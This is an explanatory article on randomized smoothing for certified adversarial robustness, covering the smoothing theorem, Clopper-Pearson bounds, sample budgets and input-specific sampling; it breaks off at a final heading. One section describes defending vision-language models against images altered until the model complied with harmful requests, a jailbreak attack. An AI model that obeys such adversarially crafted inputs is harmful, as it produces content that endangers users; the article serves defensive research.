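# Adaptive sampling in randomized smoothing: how many noisy samples a robustness certificate needs

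## What randomized smoothing certifies and why it needs samples

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose answers provably do not change when someone alters the input slightly. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Modern image classifiers are accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can usually find a change too small to see that makes the classifier assign a picture to the wrong class. Many defences against these adversarial perturbations were later broken by stronger attacks. A certified defence instead returns a radius for a given input and a proof that no perturbation smaller than that radius changes the answer.

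Most certified defences analyse the inside of the network and have had trouble scaling to large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that other certified methods could not yet handle. One of the paper's classifiers labelled 67% of test images correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. The radius is a Euclidean (ℓ2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

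Randomized smoothing takes a lot of computation because it runs the network on many noisy copies of each input, conventionally about 100,000. Adaptive sampling schemes try to use fewer by choosing the number separately for each input.

### The smoothing theorem

The method builds a smoothed classifier, g, from a base classifier, f, which is the ordinary trained network. A noisy sample is a copy of an input x made by adding to each coordinate an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). Classifying a noisy sample takes one forward pass of f. For x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return for a noisy sample.

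Let p_A be the probability that f returns its most frequent class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at x and at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The result holds for any base classifier, whatever its architecture or training. It also holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

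In practice almost everyone uses a simpler form. The probabilities of all classes sum to one, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B and using the symmetry of the normal distribution gives

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive only when p_A exceeds one half. Cohen and colleagues justified the substitution by observing that the probability not going to the top class tends to go to a single runner-up, so that little is lost. (A separate bound on p_B is possible and sometimes certifies more.)

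The proof for two classes is short enough to follow. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the question is whether class A still receives more than half of the cloud. All that anyone knows about f is that A received at least p_A of the cloud in its old position. So consider every base classifier consistent with that fact and look for the one that suffers most from the move. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on optimal hypothesis tests, the worst case is a classifier that splits space with one flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, class A keeps a probability of

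Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. This stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), in other words until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the point in general form: the bounds on the class probability at the shifted input depend only on the probability at x and on the size of the shift, and the actual value of x plays no part.

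Nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the flat-boundary classifier is possible. Two earlier guarantees for Gaussian noise gave smaller radii than this theorem does. A particular network may still be much more robust than the theorem guarantees. For example, Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one chosen input.

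The noise level σ is the same for all inputs. Raising it increases the certified radius for a given p_A, but also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. In the ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25 was the best setting for a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3.0, the best setting was σ = 1.00, which certified 12% of the images and lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%. Cohen and colleagues also trained the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones may not recognise the noisy copies.

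### From counts to a bound

The theorem takes p_A as given, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network with Gaussian noise. It is the share of the noise distribution that falls in the region of input space where f returns class A. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that region lies in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, and its shape has no usable description. Exact computation is possible for a linear classifier with two classes, where p_A has a closed formula, and for some other smoothing schemes that draw their noise from a finite set small enough to enumerate. Sampling remains the normal method for deep networks with Gaussian noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) names the resulting overhead as a main limitation of randomized smoothing.

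Among n independent noisy samples, the number k for which f returns class A follows a binomial distribution with success probability p_A. The observed share k/n estimates p_A, but it is too high about as often as it is too low, and a certificate based on an overestimate may be false. A certificate therefore needs a lower bound on p_A that is rarely too high.

The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound from 1934. It depends on the number of successes k in n trials and an allowed error probability α (alpha), by convention 0.001. The bound is the smallest success probability p at which the chance of k or more successes is above α. It rules out lower values of p because a count of k or more would then have probability α or less. For k above zero, the bound equals the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which standard statistical software computes quickly. *Clustered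 Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) gives an equivalent definition but uses β for the error probability that most of this literature calls α.

Suppose that 95 of 100 noisy samples return class A. Using the observed share of 0.95 directly in the theorem would give a radius of 1.64σ. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.845, which gives 1.01σ. If 95,000 of 100,000 samples return class A, the share is the same, but the bound rises to about 0.948 and the radius to 1.62σ. The highest bound that 100 samples can give is α^(1/100), or 0.933, when all of them return class A.

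The bound requires that the number of trials n and the class whose successes are counted both be fixed in advance. The standard procedure fixes the class by guessing it from a small batch of pilot samples, then counts successes on fresh samples. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses this procedure to certify perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints used to recognise known images.

### What the confidence level covers

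A certificate computed this way holds "with confidence 1 − α". In the formal guarantee of Cohen and colleagues, this confidence concerns the randomness inside the certification procedure. If the whole procedure were run many times on the same input, with new noise each time, at most a fraction α of the runs would return a class and a radius that do not hold. The network and the true p_A also stay fixed across runs.

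Once a run has finished, its certificate is either true or false, and 0.999 is not the probability that it is true. Voráček (2024) likewise cautions in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a confidence interval carries no guarantee for an individual estimate once it has been computed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that someone tests 10,000 inputs at a radius that the true p_A does not support for any of them. With α = 0.001, the procedure may issue up to ten certificates on average and still meet its guarantee, although every one of them rests on an overestimate of p_A.

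The error rate applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates grows with the size of the test set. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their reported figures "approximate" certified accuracy. They derived a correction for whole test sets and found it negligible when α is small.

The guarantee is in some respects stronger than it looks. A binomial count has only n + 1 possible values, so the Clopper-Pearson bound cannot have an error probability of exactly α for every p_A, and it is built to keep that probability at or below α. In the example with 100 samples, an input whose p_A is above 0.933 can never receive a bound that is too high. Even when the bound is too high, there may be no attack within the certified radius, because the theorem assumes the worst possible base classifier. However, a certificate does not show that the predicted class is correct, so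 a smoothed classifier can be robust at an input and still misclassify it.

### Finding a radius and testing a radius

People ask two different things of a certification procedure, and the number of samples they need depends on which one they ask.

The first task is to find the largest radius that the samples support for a given input. The original procedure of Cohen and colleagues does this by drawing samples, computing the bound and converting it into a radius. The usual summary over a test set is the average certified radius (ACR), which counts an input as zero if the prediction is wrong or the procedure abstains. This task has no natural stopping point because more samples will on average tighten the bound a little further, so stopping early requires choosing how much radius to give up.

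The second task starts from a target radius r chosen beforehand and asks only whether it can be certified. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, built their adaptive procedure for this setting, which they describe as standard in certification methods that do not use sampling. Voráček calls it by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. The matching summary is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified at r. Here the exact value of p_A is of no interest. It only matters on which side of a threshold it lies, and turning the simplified formula around gives that threshold:

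p_A ≥ Φ(r/σ).

For a target radius equal to σ, the threshold is Φ(1) = 0.8413, so the base classifier must return the top class on at least 84.13% of noisy copies, whatever the value of σ. Horváth and colleagues illustrate this case with r = σ = 0.25. The threshold is 0.6915 for a target of 0.5σ, 0.9772 for 2σ, and 0.9987 for 3σ. In the example above, 95 successes in 100 samples are just enough to certify a radius of σ at α = 0.001. With 94 successes, the bound falls below 0.8413 and the procedure must abstain, returning no certificate at that radius.

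### Two error rates and a number of samples

A test of a target radius can make two kinds of error. It can certify a radius that does not hold, with probability at most α, the false-certificate rate. It can also fail to certify an input that could have been certified, with probability at most β (beta), the missed-certificate rate. A false certificate is a safety failure, while a missed one only makes the classifier look less robust than it is, so there is no reason to set the two rates equal.

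Voráček points out that choosing any two of α, β and the number of samples n determines the third. Standard practice fixes α and n, so the missed-certificate rate β varies widely from input to input. Suppose the target radius is again σ and α = 0.001. An input with a true p_A of 0.95 is well above the threshold of 0.8413, but with 100 samples the test still misses it in about 38% of runs. With 1,000 samples the test practically never misses it, so another 99,000 would not change the answer. For an input at 0.85, the test succeeds in only about 1% of runs with 1,000 samples, but almost every time with 100,000. At 0.842, it fails in more than 99% of runs even with 100,000 samples.

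These differences depend on how far the true probability is from the threshold. When it is not close to the threshold, the probability of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially as n grows. In Voráček's example, the true probability is 0.5 and the task is to decide whether it lies above or below 0.4. With 1,000 samples, the chance of error is roughly two in a billion. Close to the threshold, the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance takes about four times as many samples.

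The number of samples needed depends much less on α. The width of a confidence interval scales roughly with the square root of log(1/α)/n, so making α ten times stricter, from 0.001 to 0.0001, takes only about a third more samples for the same width. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. An adaptive scheme can therefore divide α among several tests without needing many more samples, as long as it does not divide α too finely.

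Voráček argues that fixing α and β and letting n vary is more relevant in practice. An easy input would then use few samples and a hard one many. This makes the statistics harder, because the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only when it is computed once, on a number of samples chosen in advance. Recomputing it after every batch and stopping at the first favourable result creates several opportunities for a false certificate, so the overall error rate can rise above α.

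## The fixed-sample procedure and what a smaller budget loses

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated looks by fixing every sample count before the first draw. Their certification procedure, CERTIFY, takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, two sample counts and the allowed error α. With their standard settings it runs as follows:

1. Draw 100 pilot samples, run f on each, and count how often each class appears.
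2. Take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
3. Draw 100,000 new noisy samples and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's probability, using only the second count.
5. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

A wrong guess in step 2 rarely produces a false certificate. A class that is not the top class has a true probability of at most one half, so its bound exceeds one half with probability at most α, and the procedure almost always abstains. Wrong guesses do lose some valid certificates, however. If p_A is 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4, the pilot samples pick the rival in about 2% of runs, and those runs end in abstention no matter how large the second batch is.

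### Why the second batch must be fresh

Using one batch for both steps would violate the bound's requirement that the class be fixed in advance. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of one half, so that no radius holds. If the procedure fixes one of them beforehand, the bound on that class exceeds one half with probability at most α. If it instead picks whichever class leads in the large batch and bounds that class's probability from the same count, an unusually high count for either class produces a false certificate, and the error rate can reach 2α.

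Using the same samples to choose the class and compute the bound can at most double the error probability. A certificate needs a bound above one half, and spreading the probability over more classes makes it less likely that any of them collects enough samples. When p_A is well above one half, a rival class almost never leads, so the excess error is negligible. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every input, and a separate pilot batch secures it with only 0.1% of the total samples. With a budget of only 100 samples, a pilot batch of the same size would double the number needed. Reusing the samples and computing the bound at α/2 avoids this, but lowers the largest possible radius from 1.50σ to 1.45σ.

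### PREDICT returns a class without a radius

Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure, PREDICT, for the common case where a user only wants to know which class the smoothed classifier g returns. It draws a single batch of n samples and takes the counts of the two most frequent classes, n_A and n_B. It then computes the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the most frequent class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. PREDICT does not need a second batch because its test, due to Hung and Fithian, accounts for choosing the two classes from the same samples it tests.

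With 100 samples split between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it gets at least 67 of the samples. PREDICT can use so few because it only has to determine which class is ahead. Once that is clear, more samples don't change its output, whereas in CERTIFY they continue to raise the bound and the radius.

PREDICT can also return a class in cases where CERTIFY abstains. Suppose f returns class A on 40 of 100 samples, class B on 10, and many other classes a few times each on the remaining 50. A fair coin would split 50 tosses 40 to 10 or more unevenly with a probability of about 0.00002, so PREDICT returns A. CERTIFY abstains, and if the true probability of A is 0.4, it will keep abstaining at any sample size, because it replaces p_B with 1 − p_A. The full theorem with p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.51σ. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small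 images in ten classes, Voráček found that dividing α between a bound on p_A and a bound on p_B raised the average certified radius at σ = 1 from 0.50 to 0.61, without any additional samples.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 samples, it still classified 65% of the images correctly.

These abstention rates are for ordinary images, and an attacker can raise them. The certificate covers g, which nobody can evaluate exactly, so a deployed system would run PREDICT instead. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave just over half of the noisy copies classified as A. In that case g still returns A, but PREDICT will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which class A keeps a margin. The formula for the shifted probability gives the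 size of the reduction. For PREDICT to answer in about 99% of runs with 100 samples, class A must keep a probability of about 0.77, which shortens the radius by 0.74σ. With 10,000 samples, a probability of 0.53 is enough, and the radius shrinks by only 0.08σ.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even a perfect result supports only a limited radius. If f returns class A on all n samples, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which pⁿ, the chance of such a run, equals α. The bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n samples can certify is

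R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001. For comparison, the last column gives the radius when 60% of the samples return class A.

| Samples n | Bound if all samples agree | Largest possible radius | Radius if 60% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ | abstains |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.13σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.21σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.24σ |

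Turned around, the formula gives the smallest number of samples that can certify a target radius. A radius of σ takes at least 40 samples, 2σ about 300, 3σ about 5,100 and 4σ about 218,000. (Cohen and colleagues put the figure for 4σ at roughly 100,000, which is right only as an order of magnitude.)

The ceiling is visible in published results. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, certified ImageNet classifiers with 100,000 samples per image. One smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was correct and certified on 37.8% of the test images at a radius of 0.75, and on none at 1.0. The ceiling for that σ and sample count is about 0.95, so no image could have been certified at 1.0, however robust the classifier was around it.

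Extra samples increase the certified radius much more for some inputs than for others. For an input with p_A = 0.999999, the theorem would give a radius of 4.75σ if p_A were known. All samples will usually agree, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples adds 0.61σ to the certified radius, because Φ⁻¹ rises so steeply near 1 that a tiny improvement in the bound increases the radius substantially. For an input with p_A = 0.6, the theorem gives at most 0.25σ. The same 90,000 extra samples add about 0.03σ, because the bound is already close to the true p_A and Φ⁻¹ rises gently near one half.

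Extra samples also matter when p_A is so close to one half that the procedure would otherwise abstain. At p_A = 0.51, CERTIFY needs about 24,000 samples for an even chance of returning a certificate, and the radius is then at most 0.025σ. Schemes that set a budget for each input exploit these differences.

### Estimating the loss from a smaller fixed budget

A simpler option is to give every input fewer samples and accept smaller radii. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) argue that cutting the number of samples by a factor of 10 or 100 commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%.

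Their analysis needs a formula for the lower bound, and the Clopper-Pearson bound has no convenient one. They therefore replace the binomial distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. If p̂ is the observed share of class A, the bound becomes approximately

p̂ − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. Inserting the true p_A for p̂ gives the bound to expect on average, and Φ⁻¹ turns it into a radius. A second approximation, a published power formula for Φ⁻¹, then lets them write the expected radius as a fraction of the radius from unlimited samples:

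fraction kept ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z/√n.

This comes to 98% for 100,000 samples, 95% for 10,000, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100. The noise level σ cancels out, so the formula predicts the same relative loss at every σ.

The formula also leaves out the probability p_A, and this step is weaker. In the derivation, the loss for a single input contains a factor that depends on p_A, which Seferis and colleagues treat as a constant of about 12 for all p_A above 0.8. Their expression for this factor stays between roughly 10 and 13 up to p_A = 0.99, but it reaches about 21 at 0.999 and keeps growing beyond that. The normal approximation is also poor in this region. Many inputs lie there, since p_A is concentrated near 1 in the paper's own histograms. For an input on which all samples agree, reducing the budget from 100,000 to 1,000 samples lowers the exact ceiling from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, a loss of 35% compared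 with the 16% the formula predicts.

Seferis and colleagues measured how the average certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. They used networks trained by Cohen and colleagues and tested every 20th test image of CIFAR-10 and every 100th of ImageNet, at α = 0.001. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.385 with 10,000 samples, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.203 with 100. Across the four noise levels they tested, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, and cutting them to 100 reduced it by 45% to 49%.

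The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the paper reports the largest budget inconsistently. At σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.477 with the largest budget, 0.333 with 1,000 samples and 0.208 with 100. The results table gives the largest budget as 10,000 samples, but the discussion of the same results describes a cut from 100,000 to 100. The larger number is probably right, because Horváth and colleagues obtained an average radius of 0.468 at this noise level with the same kind of network and 100,000 samples, and 10,000 samples should have given a noticeably smaller radius. If so, a hundredfold cut to 1,000 samples reduced the average radius by 18% to 30%, depending on σ, and a thousandfold cut to 100 reduced it by a little over half.

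So the claim of a loss of about 20% fits a budget of 1,000 samples reasonably well, but not a budget of 100. An average also doesn't show which inputs lose most. For example, if an application needs a radius of 2σ, a budget of 100 samples certifies none of its inputs.

#### Whether the guarantee survives

The normal approximation is used to predict losses, but the certificates themselves come from a binomial lower bound. A certificate from 100 samples is therefore no more likely to be false than one from 100,000, though it covers a smaller radius. The procedure as Seferis and colleagues print it picks the class and computes the bound from the same samples, so by the argument above it guarantees only an error rate of at most 2α. Picking the class from a separate pilot batch or halving α would fix this.

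Using the approximate formula to issue certificates would be a serious error. If all 100 samples agree, the formula gives a bound of 1 and an infinite radius. If 99 agree, it gives 0.957, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.911. For an input with a true p_A of 0.95, the approximate bound would be too high in about 3.7% of runs, 37 times the allowed rate. Seferis and colleagues propose testing with 100 samples and extrapolating to the radius that a large budget would give. This can show whether more samples are worth drawing, but the extrapolated radius is not guaranteed.

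### Carrying the small budget over to vision-language models

Small budgets matter more when each sample takes a lot of computation. A vision-language model, which generates text from an image and a text prompt, needs far more computation per sample than an image classifier. It also doesn't output a class. If every distinct text counted as a separate class, the outputs for two noisy copies of an image would rarely match, and no class would reach a probability of one half.

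Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model, called an oracle, to sort the generated texts into classes. They describe three uses. In content moderation, the oracle labels each answer as harmful or harmless. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, the commands are the classes, and the oracle only has to correct misspellings. For open-ended answers, the oracle compares each new answer with those already collected. If an earlier answer has the same meaning, it gains a vote. Otherwise, the new answer starts a new class. In all three cases, they add noise to the image and keep the prompt fixed, so the certificate covers only changes to the image. In content moderation, it covers the label "harmless" but not the answer's wording.

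The oracle makes mistakes, and the certificate has to allow for them. Suppose there are two classes and the oracle errs with probability ε in either direction. If the model produces harmless answers with probability p, the oracle reports them with probability

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p turns a lower bound on q into a lower bound on p, namely (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When the bound on q is above one half and ε is below one half, this correction can only raise the bound. Seferis and colleagues conclude that one may use the uncorrected bound even without knowing ε. This is also safer, because using too large an ε in the formula would overstate p.

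The conclusion depends on the oracle making both kinds of error at the same rate. For example, an oracle might pass 20% of harmful answers as harmless but never flag a harmless answer as harmful. If it reports harmless answers 60% of the time, the true share is only 50%, and no positive radius can be certified. The uncorrected bound could still approach 0.6 and give a certified radius of 0.25σ. A moderation model may well have such a bias, so anyone relying on these certificates would have to measure the two error rates separately.

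The 2025 work keeps the 2024 formula for the number of samples but derives it under weaker assumptions, requiring only that most inputs have a p_A above 0.7, whatever the shape of the distribution. Dividing the fraction of the radius kept at n samples by the fraction kept at a larger number N gives the expected ratio of the two radii. With 100 samples, the formula predicts 56% of the radius from 1,000 samples and 49% of the radius from 10,000. A companion result shows that the average loss of certified accuracy, over all p_A thresholds between 0.5 and 1, is at most about z/√n, or 33 percentage points for 100 samples and 10 for 1,000. The formula's constant of 1.64 depends on the same treatment of inputs near p_A = 1 as in the 2024 work.

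The experiments tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, and used the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. The prompts came from earlier work and paired harmful requests with images that attackers had altered until the model complied. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 100 samples gave roughly 60% of the average radius from 1,000 samples and about half of that from 10,000, close to the prediction. Certified accuracy fell less, by around 10% relative to 1,000 samples and 15% relative to 10,000. For one of the prompts shown, the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise, so it could not be certified harmless at any budget. A small trial batch is enough to detect such a case.

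A loss of half the radius is not minimal, though Seferis and colleagues use that word for the effect of using two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples. Small budgets are easier to justify by certified accuracy, since many prompts stay certified at modest radii. With 100 samples and σ = 0.5, however, no certified radius can exceed 0.75.

### More radius from the same samples

Voráček gains some radius with the same budget by using the part of the error allowance that the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound leaves unused. When the true p_A is above α^(1/n), the ordinary bound uses none of its allowance. A slightly higher bound would also add the most radius for these inputs.

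His randomized Clopper-Pearson interval uses up the allowance with one extra random number. After counting k successes, the procedure draws W uniformly between 0 and 1. The lower bound is the smallest p for which

P(more than k successes) + W · P(exactly k successes) > α.

With W = 1, this is the ordinary bound. As W falls towards 0, the bound rises towards the ordinary bound for k + 1 successes. It is therefore never lower than the ordinary bound, and it requires no extra forward passes.

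Voráček proves that this interval contains the true probability p_A with probability exactly 1 − α, for every value of p_A. He also proves that no other valid lower bound rules out values below the true p_A more often. For example, suppose there are two samples, α = 0.05 and p_A = 0.5. The ordinary bound is 0.224 even when both samples succeed, so it is never too high. The randomized bound is too high when both samples succeed and W is at most 0.2. These events have probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, so the bound is too high with probability 0.05, which equals α.

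The gain is largest when all samples agree. The bound is then (α/W)^(1/n), if W > α. At W = 0.5, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ with 100,000 samples and from 1.50σ to 1.55σ with 100. On CIFAR-10, Voráček found the clearest improvement at the large-radius end of the certified-accuracy curve, where accuracy drops suddenly to zero under the ordinary bound.

Two runs on the same classifier and input can now certify different radii even when their counts are identical. If all 100 samples agree in both runs, a draw of W = 0.9 gives 1.51σ and a draw of W = 0.1 gives 1.70σ. When W is at most α, the bound is 1 and the certified radius is infinite, which is false for practically any real classifier. This happens in one in a thousand runs where all samples agree. It is consistent with the guarantee because α limits how often a certificate is false, not how large the error is.

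The confidence level therefore covers the draw of W as well as the noise, and it assumes that W is drawn only once. Someone who redraws W ten times and reports the largest radius can raise the false-certificate rate to nearly ten times α, without running the network again. Anyone else checking the certificate needs the counts, the value of W, and some assurance that this value was the first one drawn.

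## Two-stage sampling that sets a budget for each input

A uniform budget gives every input the same number of noisy samples, although an input with p_A near 1 gains far more radius from them than one with p_A near one half. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li et al., 2022) introduces Input-Specific Sampling (ISS), which draws a small pilot batch and uses it to decide how many samples the input should get. Only the number of samples varies between inputs, while the network and the noise level σ stay the same.

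They illustrate the idea with two inputs whose p_A is 0.51 and 0.99. Drawing 35,000 samples for the first and 65,000 for the second, instead of 50,000 for each, lowers the first input's typical radius by about 0.003σ and raises the second's by about 0.006σ at α = 0.001. The average radius therefore increases without extra computation.

A normal approximation explains why the second input should get more. The radius that an input loses because p_A has to be estimated from n samples is roughly

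σ · z · c(p_A)/√n, with c(p) = √(p(1 − p)) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is 3.09 for a one-sided bound at α = 0.001. (Seferis and colleagues use the two-sided value, 3.29.) The numerator of c measures how much the observed share varies between runs, and the denominator measures how steeply the radius responds to a change in that share. The factor c is 1.25 at p_A = 0.51 and 3.73 at p_A = 0.99. For a fixed total, the summed loss is smallest when each input's number of samples is proportional to c to the power 2/3. For these two inputs that means about 33,000 and 67,000 samples, close to the split in the example.

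The gain is small, and the certification procedure also abstains more often on the first input. At p_A = 0.51, it abstains in about 8% of runs with 50,000 samples and in about 26% with 35,000.

### The decline limit and the lookup table

ISS has the user set a limit on the decline instead of searching for the best split of a fixed total of samples. The decline is the radius an input loses because it gets fewer samples than the full budget. The limit can be absolute, such as 0.05, or relative, such as 5% of the full-budget radius.

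If p_A were known, the required number of samples could be calculated directly. Assuming that the observed share of successes equals p_A exactly, one can compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for any sample size n, including the full budget, and convert it into a radius. The required number is the smallest n for which the difference between its radius and the full budget's radius stays within the limit. This number depends on p_A, α, σ, the full budget and the limit, but not on the network or the image, so ISS can calculate it once for a range of values of p_A and store the results in a lookup table.

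The table below compares the two kinds of limit. The figures come from the Clopper-Pearson bound with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and a full budget of 100,000 samples.

| True p_A | Radius with 100,000 samples | Samples needed, absolute limit 0.05 | Samples needed, relative limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | none | 90,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 4,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 6,300 | 4,400 |
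| 0.99 | 2.29 | 18,000 | 5,700 |
| 0.999 | 3.00 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.9999 | 3.49 | 65,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 82,000 | 47,000 |

An absolute limit on the loss of radius saves the most samples on inputs with an intermediate p_A and very few on those with p_A near 1. At p_A = 0.51, the whole radius is smaller than the loss the user has accepted, so taken literally the limit requires no samples. A relative limit protects such small radii, but it requires 90,000 samples to keep a radius of about 0.01 from shrinking by more than 5%.

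The absolute limit is in the same units as the radius, so its effect depends on σ. A decline of 0.05 is 0.05σ when σ is 1 but 0.2σ when σ is 0.25. At the lower noise level, an input on which all samples agree needs about 45,000 samples instead of 82,000.

### From the pilot batch to the certificate

Since p_A is unknown, ISS has to estimate it before it can use the table. The procedure for one input runs as follows:

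1. Draw a pilot batch of noisy samples, run the base classifier on each, and count how many fall in the leading class.
2. Compute a two-sided confidence interval for the probability of that class.
3. Look up the number of samples at the lower and the upper end of the interval, and take the larger.
4. Draw further samples until the total reaches that number, compute a lower bound on p_A from the final count, and convert it into a radius.

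Step 3 guards against an unlucky pilot batch. Under a relative limit, the required number of samples falls and then rises as p_A grows, so its maximum on any interval is at one of the two ends. Taking the larger of the two end values covers every p_A in the interval. Under an absolute limit, the larger value is almost always at the upper end.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 pilot samples fall in the leading class and σ is 1. A 99.9% interval for that class's probability, p_A, then runs from about 0.865 to 0.929. With an absolute limit of 0.05, the lower end requires about 5,550 samples and the upper end about 7,300, so the input gets 7,300. If p_A is 0.9, this is about 1,000 more samples than necessary.

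Inputs near the top of the range can get many more samples than they need. If all 1,000 pilot samples agree, the upper end of the interval is 1 and the input gets 82,000 samples. This happens in 37% of runs for an input with a p_A of 0.999, although 40,000 samples would be enough. A larger pilot batch would separate these cases better, but it would have to be drawn for every input, including those that need few samples or cannot be certified at all.

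### Savings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues report that ISS made certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet more than three times as fast while reducing the certified radius by 0.05. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0 and an absolute limit of 0.05, the running time fell from 962 minutes to 250. A uniform budget that also took 250 minutes gave an average certified radius of 0.917, compared with 0.958 for ISS. They also found that ISS gave a higher average radius than uniform budgets across a wide range of other settings.

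The comparison at equal time is more informative, because any method becomes faster if it draws fewer samples. It also helps show where the advantage comes from. If the 962-minute run used the customary 100,000 samples per image, a uniform budget that takes 250 minutes would be about 26,000 samples per image. At σ = 1, that budget lowers the radius by only 0.012 for an input with p_A = 0.6, by 0.016 at 0.9 and by 0.035 at 0.99. ISS with a limit of 0.05 may lower the radius by more in all three cases. The uniform budget lowers it by more than 0.05 only when p_A is above roughly 0.996, and by 0.35 at p_A = 1.

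All of the 0.041 advantage in the average must then come from images for which the base classifier gives almost every noisy copy the same label. ISS certifies larger radii for these images and somewhat smaller ones for the rest, so whether it is an improvement depends on which radii the user needs.

### The limit on the decline is approximate

Voráček describes the control of the decline as an approximate heuristic. It is approximate because the lookup table assumes that the observed share of successes will equal p_A. In a real run the share varies, and the bound varies with it.

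For the input with p_A = 0.9 that gets 7,300 samples, the decline would be about 0.045 if the observed share were exactly 0.9. But random variation in the count moves the certified radius by about 0.02 in either direction, so the decline exceeds 0.05 in about 40% of runs and 0.07 in about 10%. The pilot batch can also introduce error, because its interval may not contain p_A. Taking the larger of the two sample sizes leaves some slack, but it doesn't guarantee that a single run will stay within the limit.

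A user can still plan with such a limit because the variations largely cancel over many images, so the mean loss stays close to the value predicted in the table. If the limit held on average in the ImageNet experiment, the full budget would have given an average radius of at most about 1.01.

Exceeding the limit is also safe, because the certificate becomes smaller but remains valid. Voráček notes that work on Monte Carlo estimation by Dagum and colleagues in 1995 offers a way to make this sort of allocation rigorous in a certain sense, and that a confidence sequence lets sampling stop, with a guarantee, once the interval is short enough.

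In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) survey ways to reduce the computation randomized smoothing needs, including an input-specific scheme that uses fewer samples but lowers the average certified radius. They find the empirical results of such techniques promising but say the theory to justify them is often missing. This criticism applies differently to ISS's decline limit and to its certificate.

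### Counting the pilot samples again

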